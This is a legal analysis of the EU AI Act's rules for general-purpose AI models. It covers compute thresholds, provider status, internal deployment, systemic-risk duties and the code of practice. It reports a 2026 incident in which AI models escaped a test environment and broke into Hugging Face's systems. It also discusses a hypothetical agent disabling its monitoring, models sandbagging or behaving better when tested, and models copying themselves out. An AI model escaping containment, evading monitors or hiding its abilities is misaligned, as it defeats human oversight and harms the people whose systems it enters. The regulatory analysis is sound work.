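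The draft of April 2025 would have covered more models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the threshold was originally 10²² and that the Commission turned a presumption into an "indicative criterion". The Commission explained that several of the small models behind the lower figure came from academic groups and non-profits, which had trained them only for research. (One paragraph of the final version still mentions models "presumed" to be general-purpose, apparently a leftover from the draft.)

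The criterion is only indicative, so there are exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it generates text and took 10²⁴ operations to train. A model below the threshold can "exceptionally" count if it is general enough. A company with an unusual model therefore has to consult the wording of Article 3(63). The criterion works well for ordinary chatbots, whose status was already fairly clear, but much less well for small or specialised models.

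### Working out the number

For a standard language model, the guidelines suggest a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model learns from tokens, which are words and pieces of words. For each token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

| Model | Calculation | Operations | Result |
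|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from the Commission's annex | 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Below 10²³ |
| Even smaller model from the annex, with more text | 6 × 600 million × 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Above 10²³ |
| Large model (invented) | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning that large model (invented) | 6 × 400 billion × 10 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 0.07% of the original training |

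The two small models show that the guidelines' test differs from Recital 98's. The model with 3.8 billion parameters is well above the recital's one-billion mark but falls short of the Commission's threshold. The one with 600 million parameters is below the recital's mark but passes the Commission's threshold because its developer trained it on 11 times as much text as the larger model.

In early 2025, Caputo asked in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* whether the Act covered a model like GPT-3. Under the guidelines it probably does, because OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens.

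Developers may use other methods, such as multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The extra duties for systemic risk apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, Caputo's figure for leading models in early 2025, crosses this threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

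Over time, the presumption can come to cover models that don't meet the definition. The threshold stays at 10²⁵ operations until the Commission changes it, but the definition compares models with "the most advanced models", so its standard rises whenever a better model comes out. A new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could be far less capable than the best ones and still fall under the presumption.

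Its provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must notify within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of fulfilling the duties. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

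The result also depends on which operations count. Providers must include those used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the provider keeps the best ten, the operations used to write all 100 count. Operations used for safety testing and failed experiments are excluded.

When a developer distils a larger "parent" model into a smaller one by teaching the smaller model to imitate it, the computation used to train the parent doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. A company could therefore spend 10²⁶ operations on a model it never sells, and sell a distilled version that stays below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but it would first have to notice it.

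Caputo raises a related problem with reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing longer before they reply. The guidelines count the extra training that teaches a model to reason, but not the computation it does for users after release.

### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

ESM3 is a family of AI models for biology. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in what is missing. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that it could make parts of developing a biological weapon easier, and that its provider should have to assess and reduce this risk. They conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate it. (Their risk ratings are their own judgments, and they cite other researchers who doubt that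 current biological tools add much to real-world risk.)

The Act can be read either way on whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters, more than Recital 98 requires, and it can perform several tasks, such as generating new protein sequences and predicting protein structures. Annex XIII, which sets the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. This suggests the legislators had biology in mind, although a general chatbot can also read and write such sequences. But all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and the typical examples in Recital 99 are models that generate text, audio, images or video.

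The guidelines make it harder to include ESM3. A protein sequence is a string of letters, but the Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which suggests it meant human language. It also lists models trained specifically for physical systems as out of scope if they can perform only a narrow set of tasks. Qureshi and colleagues think this excludes ESM3. That is slightly too strong, since the guidelines allow exceptions, but a provider could reasonably rely on the guidelines to treat ESM3 as out of scope.

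The computing threshold may be a bigger obstacle than Qureshi and colleagues realise. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for the smallest model, ten times the threshold. But 1.4 billion parameters and their figure of 771 billion tokens imply only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, far below the threshold. The higher number probably belongs to the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an interface with safety filters. The smallest model, which anyone can download, seems to fail both the computing threshold and the language requirement. Dropping the language requirement from the guidelines, one remedy they suggest, would then not be enough to cover that model.

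The Commission cannot designate ESM3 directly, because Article 51 applies only to models that already count as general-purpose. It would first have to interpret "generality" more broadly, which it could do without new legislation. Alternatively, Parliament and the Council could amend Article 51 to cover dangerous but specialised models. The Act's current structure makes sense for chatbots, whose dangers come largely from their breadth, but a model limited to proteins can be dangerous because of its specialisation.

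### Who is the provider of a modified model?

Recital 97 says that companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but no article specifies when doing so makes a company a provider. If every modification did, a shop that adapted a chatbot to answer questions about its products would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. A developer that retrained an open model on trillions of words would need neither if modifications never counted.

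The Commission considers a company that modifies a model to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so in practice the company would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For the invented large model in the table, that is more than 5 trillion tokens, 500 times as many as in the fine-tuning example. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level.

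A company that does not know and cannot estimate how much computing power went into training the original model should set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For the same 400-billion-parameter model, this lowers the limit from 5 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion. When developers keep their training figures secret, their customers can therefore become providers after doing less training of their own.

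A developer that becomes a provider by modifying an existing model has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the new provider must notify the Commission, assess the risks and mitigate them.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. Someone with access to the model's parameters can undo much of its safety training with a tiny fraction of the original computation. This could greatly increase the systemic risk while staying far below the one-third threshold. The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is a heavy responsibility for a company that has released its model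 openly and no longer controls what people do with it.

The AI Office could instead treat the person who removed the safeguards as a provider, since the one-third rule is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as a fixed rule, saying that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Anyone who relied on that answer and stayed below the threshold could fairly object to being treated as a provider.

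### When is a model on the market?

Article 3(9) defines placing a model on the market as making it available on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(10) adds that this must happen "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission gives downloads, cloud services, chatbots and phone apps as examples.

A developer outside the EU can also become a provider without selling anything there itself. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The developer is the provider of the model unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU. If it has, the Canadian company becomes the provider of a model that it did not train.

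Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities, as the same model. A provider can therefore keep the later deadline if it continues to improve an old model, but not if it trains a new one from scratch.

Whether the duties cover internal use is less clear. According to Recital 97, they should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission counts all other internal use as placing the model on the market. On that reading, an insurer that trained its own model and used it to decide claims would clearly have placed it on the market.

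It is less clear what this means for AI developers, which often use their best models internally first. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model may be "essential" for providing that product, but the developer could reply that its engineers would have managed without the unreleased model, only more slowly. The Commission has not given an example of this kind. The Commission's reading also stretches the wording of the articles, because a company that uses its own model has not obviously supplied it to a market, and a recital alone cannot extend the articles to cover that use.

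### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two models were involved, including its flagship, Sol. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had to manage its risks during tests as well, but it is harder to determine whether the same duty applied to the research model.

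Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, derives a narrow reading from the definitions. Together with Article 2(8), the argument runs as follows:

1. Only a provider has duties, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market.
2. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that happens.
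3. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service.
4. OpenAI therefore had no duties under the Act for a research model that it had not released.

The broad reading starts from Article 55, which obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. Recital 114 extends this to the entire lifecycle, which the Commission believes begins with the large pre-training run. A provider must also notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which can be before training starts. This requirement would be odd if the Act did not apply until release. The Commission told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training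 run until its retirement".

The two sets of provisions can be reconciled for a model that eventually reaches the market. The research itself is exempt, but the provider must be able to show that it managed the risks throughout development. They are harder to reconcile for a model that never reaches the market. A company might cancel a release because the model did something terrible in testing, and on the narrow reading it would never have had a duty to prevent that behaviour. Recital 97 supports a broader reading, since it states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. But the same recital ties the obligations to placing on the market, and Article 2(8) is worded much more firmly than either passage.

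Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models did reach the real world, but an accidental escape from a simulation hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation.

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a compromise in which the Article 2(8) exemption covers a model only until it is deployed, even internally. On his reading, the exemption ends once employees start using the model for their work, unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research and development. His argument relies partly on the term "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". Recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as being on the market.

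This is a reasonable way to make the provisions fit together, but it may not help with the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had only tested the research model, Pistillo's reading would exempt the model too. If employees were already using it, OpenAI could argue that this use was outside the EU or only for research.

The AI Office may find it easier to rely on the Commission's broad notion of a "model". If the research model came from the same pre-training run as a model that OpenAI already sold in the EU, the Commission would consider them the same model, and Article 2(8) would no longer apply. OpenAI could object that, according to Recital 97, fine-tuning can produce new models.

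| Model under test | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| New version from the same pre-training run as a model on the market | Arguably no duties until release | Duties apply, because it is the same model |
| New model that the provider plans to sell in the EU | No duties until release | Duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run |
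| Model that the company uses only internally | No duties | Duties apply if the use is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights in the EU |
| Research model that nobody uses outside tests | No duties | Unclear |

The narrow reading is stronger for a research model with no connection to a product, because the definitions and Article 2(8) all support it. The broad reading is better for a model being developed for the market, since otherwise the references to development in Article 55 would mean very little. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus on unreleased models, and described the Act as product legislation. Some remedies, such as the AI Office recalling a model, also work only if the model has entered the market.

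The Commission is nevertheless acting on the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office asked OpenAI for information after finding its voluntary disclosures insufficient. It also questioned Anthropic, one of whose models had entered three outside organisations' systems. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The AI Office would then have to explain which duties applied to a model that OpenAI had never released.

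## Systemic risk and state-of-the-art testing

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models are in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires providers to test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify which tests to run, how much risk may remain or what kind of attacker the security must stop. The code of practice of July 2025 fills in many of these details for the companies that sign it, but lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

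### Four duties and their open terms

According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by adversarial testing. A standardised protocol may not be state of the art, because experts need time to agree on it, and by then someone may have developed a better test. A provider then has to choose between the accepted method and the newest one. It is also unclear whether "reflecting the state of the art" describes both the protocols and the tools or only the tools. The article does not name a test or set a result that a model has to achieve. If a provider does not rely on an approved code or a harmonised standard, the Commission assesses its methods, but the article requires only that they be "adequate".

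Providers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A provider could claim to have mitigated a risk whether it reduced it by a tenth or by nine tenths. The word "possible" sets no minimum likelihood. Almost any disaster is possible, and a provider cannot study them all, so it needs some way to decide which to take seriously.

Article 55 requires model developers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, but the definition of that term, in Article 3(49), was written for AI systems. It covers incidents in which a system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. Some of the worst things that can happen to a model do not fit this list. If thieves copy its parameters, for example, none of these harms has occurred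 yet. Developers must report incidents "without undue delay", which could mean hours or weeks.

Finally, providers must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Whether security is adequate depends on the attacker. Measures that stop an ordinary criminal may not stop a foreign intelligence service, and the article mentions neither.

### What is a systemic risk?

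Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" found in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model and sell the results.

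The late change from "and" to "or" made the part about the market harder to read, but the word "specific" also causes a problem. Suppose only the best model of one year can guide a beginner through a cyberattack, and two years later 30 models can. The help is no longer specific to the most advanced models, so on a literal reading the risk could stop being systemic, even though the help is no less harmful.

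Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The meaning of "high-impact capabilities" shifts as companies release better models, and the computing threshold is precise but doesn't identify which harms the legislature wanted to prevent. Someone else therefore has to decide what the systemic risks are. Carey expects developers to have a lot of influence over this decision because they have the expertise, and to favour risks they can measure over risks to fundamental rights.

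Carey also objects that the duties apply to the model, although people are harmed through the systems that companies build with it. Few duties may apply to a chatbot itself, even if it is built on a model with systemic risk.

A fixed list of risks in the Act, however, would soon have been out of date. Carey gives the example of EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape. Experts later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large ones, which are more likely to produce large offspring. Carey accepts that detailed rules make it harder for regulators to adapt, and does not want to leave general-purpose models unregulated. The experts who wrote the safety part of the code worried that their own text would also become outdated. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked for regular reviews, for example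 every two years, and for emergency updates in exceptional cases.

Carey is right that the definition gives providers little guidance, but the legislature could have given them more without fixing a list of risks permanently. It could have put a short list in an annex and let the Commission amend it, as it let the Commission amend the computing threshold.

### The named risks

The Act does not list specific systemic risks, but the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does. A company that signs the code must treat four risks as systemic, even if it disagrees. Independent experts wrote the code, signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

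The experts published three drafts before the final version. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* dates the first to 14 November 2024. That draft listed six risks, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) listed four.

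| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Named | Named | Named; accidents added | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Manipulation | Named, with disinformation | Named, if large-scale and harmful | Named, if harmful | Named, if harmful |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as "loss of human oversight" | Named | Named |
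| AI that automates AI research | Named separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Named | Named | An example for "potential consideration" | An example to draw on when compiling further risks |

Discrimination is the most important deletion. Oliver and colleagues said they wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the other risks serious, but thought that the Act's rules on AI systems and other laws, such as the GDPR, dealt with them better. Deleting discrimination fits the definition of systemic risk, since an old and simple model can discriminate as easily as a new one.

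Carey, writing about the third draft, sees the lower status of fundamental rights as evidence that developers prefer risks they can quantify. Discrimination is a poor example of this, because an auditor can compare how often a model rejects men and women with similar qualifications, but there is no test as simple for how likely humans are to lose control of a model.

The final code is also somewhat stricter than the draft that Carey criticised. A signatory must now list further risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and then decide which of them are. The code adopts one reading of the Act's definition, under which every systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. The considerations in the second draft had mentioned only a "significant impact". A company whose model discriminated against a small minority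 could use the final wording to leave that risk out, although it could not leave out any of the four named risks this way.

In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because "systemic risk" must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the code. But the list stayed in the code, so a provider that does not sign has to work from the definition and the examples in Recital 110.

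### From finding a risk to accepting it

The code turns the duty to "assess and mitigate" into a procedure. Signatories must complete the procedure at least once before placing a model on the market and must run lighter tests at set points during development.

1. Identify the systemic risks, including the four named ones, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
2. Analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out the paths to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
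3. Compare the results with the company's own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, add safeguards and start again. The company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until the risk is acceptable.

The company describes its general approach in a Safety and Security Framework and the results for each model in a Model Report, and sends both to the AI Office. The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market. The company can submit it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately provides an interim report with its main reasons for proceeding.

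The code uses "state of the art" even more often than the Act does, so the term's definition matters. In the third draft, a method was state-of-the-art if relevant industry consensus or AI Office guidance recognised it as such. A company could have looked this up, at least where guidance existed. The final code instead defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers of these models accept as working best.

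The new definition is more demanding, because companies cannot meet it by agreeing among themselves that their current tests are good enough. But it no longer identifies anyone who can confirm that a method qualifies. The standard it sets also keeps rising, because when all the leading companies adopt an excellent new test and accept it as the best available, that test becomes best practice, and the state of the art must then be something better.

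The more specific testing rules are more helpful. Results must be accurate, reproducible and a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Testers must try to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as people who might misuse it could, and must reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities. If appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. The company must also give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials need not rely only on the scores.

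### Testing by outsiders

Independent testing appears only in Recital 114, and only "as appropriate". The code's drafters therefore had to decide when it is appropriate, and they changed their minds more than once.

The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release but did not define how much was enough. The second draft was more detailed and much narrower. A company would not need outside assessors for a risk if it could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, and if it had the expertise and information to do the assessment itself. Providers had reportedly called the market for evaluators immature and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted mandatory testing.

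The third draft moved towards mandatory testing by requiring an independent assessment of every identified systemic risk, unless the model was similar to, or derived from, one that was already safe enough. The rule would have started only in November 2025, to give companies time to find assessors.

The final code keeps this basic approach without the delay, but it requires outsiders only to evaluate the model. The third draft had asked them to assess the systemic risk more broadly. There are two exceptions:

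- The company does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable reference model. Any model that was on the market before July 2025 can be a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, so the exception is of little use for a new flagship model.
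- The company can also go ahead if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company chooses the evaluators. The code prohibits them from depending on the company financially, but does not specify how much of their income can come from one developer before they count as dependent. It also does not require the company to follow their advice. The company must submit any available reports from the evaluators and explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

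### Security goals and incident deadlines

A signatory decides what security is adequate by setting a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. At a minimum, the code requires the company to protect the model against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The minimum also covers outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. These groups have major infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the company.

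This is much clearer than "adequate". The code also lists measures such as encrypting the parameters, checking the backgrounds of staff with access to them and keeping a register of every device that stores them. A company may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective. The main open question is whether it must protect its model against states. The code does not mention states by name, but the goal must cover "other expected threat actors", and the developer of a model with valuable military uses should probably expect a state to try to steal it. The security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

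For incidents, the code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for an initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model's parameters leaving secure storage | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

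The five-day category fills the gap by covering stolen models. It would also cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if the duties applied to the models involved. After the initial report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The deadlines are exact, but they run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be hard to determine. Suppose a hospital buys an app built on the model, a doctor accepts a wrong dose that the app suggested, and the patient dies. The hospital may tell the maker of the app, which may need months to establish that the model caused the error. The model's developer would have ten days to report from when it learned of the involvement. It must also report a reasonable suspicion, so it could not wait for proof. But a developer that makes it hard for customers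 to report problems will learn of fewer incidents. The code therefore requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and to help others report them.

### Loss of control, from the article to the framework

Suppose a company develops a coding agent that can work alone for several days. In one test, the agent switches off a monitoring program because it slows the work down. The company wants to release the model and has signed the code of practice, so it must deal with the risk that people will lose control of the model.

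The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The third draft tied this risk to large-scale threats to safety or security, or to other systemic risks. The final definition drops that link, so the company cannot dismiss the risk just because its agent has not yet threatened anyone.

| Step | What is fixed | What the company decides |
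|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks | Whether loss of control is one, what to do about it and how much |
| Identification | Loss of control is a systemic risk | How many scenarios to write and in what detail |
| Analysis | It must run state-of-the-art tests, look for unexpected behaviour and estimate probability and severity | Which tests to run, and whether to express the estimate in numbers or words |
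| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluators must test the model, unless an exception applies | Which qualified evaluators to appoint and what to do about their findings |
| Acceptance criteria | It must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | Where each tier begins, which tiers are acceptable and how large the safety margin is |
| Mitigation | Safeguards must be appropriate and withstand attempts to get around them | Which safeguards to use, such as monitoring, retraining or limited access |
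| Decision | It may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is unacceptable |

The company must therefore investigate why the agent switched off the monitor. Test results will be hard to interpret, because a model that avoids oversight may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The code requires methods that minimise this problem, but it cannot supply one that works. If the agent performs well in the next round of tests, the company has to judge whether the agent has become safer or better at recognising tests.

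The incident may not need a separate report. If the agent caused no harm, the event would probably count as a near miss under the code, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. After a near miss, the company may still have to review its framework or, once the model is on the market, update the Model Report.

The last step takes place in the company's own framework. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code, with placeholders where a real company has to supply its own content. To take two invented tiers for loss of control, one company might set its critical tier at a model that can copy itself to an outside server and avoid detection for a week, and another at a model that can do a year's work of a ten-person research team without help. Both tiers are based on capabilities and could be made measurable. The coding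 agent might reach the second tier but not the first, in which case only the second company would have to add safeguards before releasing it.

Outsiders may find it hard to compare such choices. According to the third draft, the second draft would have required companies to publish their frameworks, with redactions. Under the final code, a company publishes only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

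### How much risk is acceptable?

The code does not define "acceptable" or give a figure for it. It requires a company to explain how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, but the company uses those same criteria to decide what is acceptable. A company that estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophe could set its limit at 2% and pass, while another with the same estimate and a limit of 0.1% would have to stop.

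The drafters knew about this gap from the start. The first draft required at least one tier at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and its list of open questions included what the tiers should be and whether a standard was already emerging. The final code leaves the answer to the companies. The second draft had also suggested checking whether a company's framework was as rigorous as those of similar providers, which would at least have exposed the most lenient ones. The drafters dropped that check when they removed all such performance indicators from the third draft.

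The rules became stricter in one respect. The first draft would have allowed a company to justify a release with a cost-benefit analysis, so large expected profits or benefits to users might have outweighed a serious risk. The final rule on whether to proceed has no such exception.

There are good reasons not to put a numerical risk limit in the code. Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve fails because thousands have failed, but nobody has comparable records of humans permanently losing control of an advanced AI model. A company could meet even a strict-looking common limit, such as one in a million, by making optimistic assumptions. Capability tiers at least refer to something testers can observe. The developer also knows its model best and can revise its tiers faster than its drafters can revise the code.

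These arguments support letting companies measure the risk. They give much less support for letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable, because most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in that decision. The company also has a conflict of interest that even perfect tests would not remove, since it earns money if it releases the model and may lose customers to a competitor if it waits.

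The AI Office can partly limit the companies' freedom. It receives the unredacted frameworks, so it can see when one company tolerates a risk that another does not. It can also ask whether a tier is "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. But to reject a tier as too lenient, the AI Office would have to decide for itself how much risk the public should bear, because neither Article 55 nor the code sets that level.

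## The code of practice: who wrote it and what force it has

The AI Office asked 13 independent experts to write the code of practice. Article 56 of the AI Act lists the subjects that a code should cover but hardly explains who should write it. Neither Parliament nor the Council voted on the tests, deadlines and security goals in the code. Companies then chose whether to sign it, and the Commission and the national governments' representatives judged whether it was good enough.

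### Thirteen experts and 1,400 participants

The Act relies on a code of practice because its rules on general-purpose models were added late in the negotiations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that this left the rules underspecified, and that formal standard-setting was too slow to supply the missing detail before the rules applied. Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force.

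The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and received 427 responses to its first consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. The experts published drafts in November, December and March and took comments after each one. They delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process.

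The 13 unpaid experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only those in charge of copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal. The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to coordinate the groups but never did, and the chapters came to differ in style and structure.

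Such a role for outside experts is unusual in EU law. Under the GDPR, companies and their associations write their own codes of conduct. Standards bodies work by consensus. The chairs of the AI code did not need consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. Yet Article 56 mentions independent experts only in passing, among those who "may support the process".

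The AI Office chose the chairs, wrote the consultation questions and gave legal advice on the drafts. National governments had much less influence. The AI Board, on which they sit, did not set up its group on general-purpose models until the end of 2024, and no national authority was ready to take part. Members of the European Parliament commented on every draft, although Article 56 gives them no role.

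The fullest public account of all this is by a co-chair of the copyright group, who used public documents and personal experience. The co-chair is frank about the problems, but helped to write the code and signed a confidentiality declaration.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The Commission did not explain why its list was shorter, but signatories may withdraw at any time. Meta has refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

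Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had confirmed companies could choose among the chapters. They cannot, however, use a chapter they reject to demonstrate compliance. The Act does not clearly allow xAI's choice. Article 56 lets providers of models without systemic risk leave out the safety part, but xAI kept that part and left out the other chapters.

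The validity of a partial signature depends partly on whether there is one code or three. The signature form refers to "the Code of Practice", while the Commission describes the code as "three separately authored chapters". If it is a single code, signing only one chapter might not count as adhering to it. A court may never have to decide, since companies benefit from being able to sign only part of the code and the Commission accepts it.

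| Company | Documentation and copyright | Systemic risk | Summary of training content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Relies on the code | Relies on the code | Must use the AI Office's template |
| xAI | Must show other adequate means | Relies on the code | Must use the template |
| Meta | Must show other adequate means | The same, for any model with systemic risk | Must use the template |

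Far more companies signed a second code under the AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). That code also covers businesses that use generative AI, whereas the first is for developers of general-purpose models, of which there are few.

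### What a signature does

The original Act provided for up to three steps:

1. A provider signs the code voluntarily.
2. The AI Office and the AI Board assess whether the code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. Both published positive assessments on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began.
3. The Commission may approve the code by an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission had not done this when the Digital Omnibus removed the power in July 2026.

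After the second step, the Commission lets signatories use the code to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The AI Office could accept that a company had kept every commitment in the code and still find the company in breach of Article 55. The Office would then have to explain why a code it had judged adequate was not enough.

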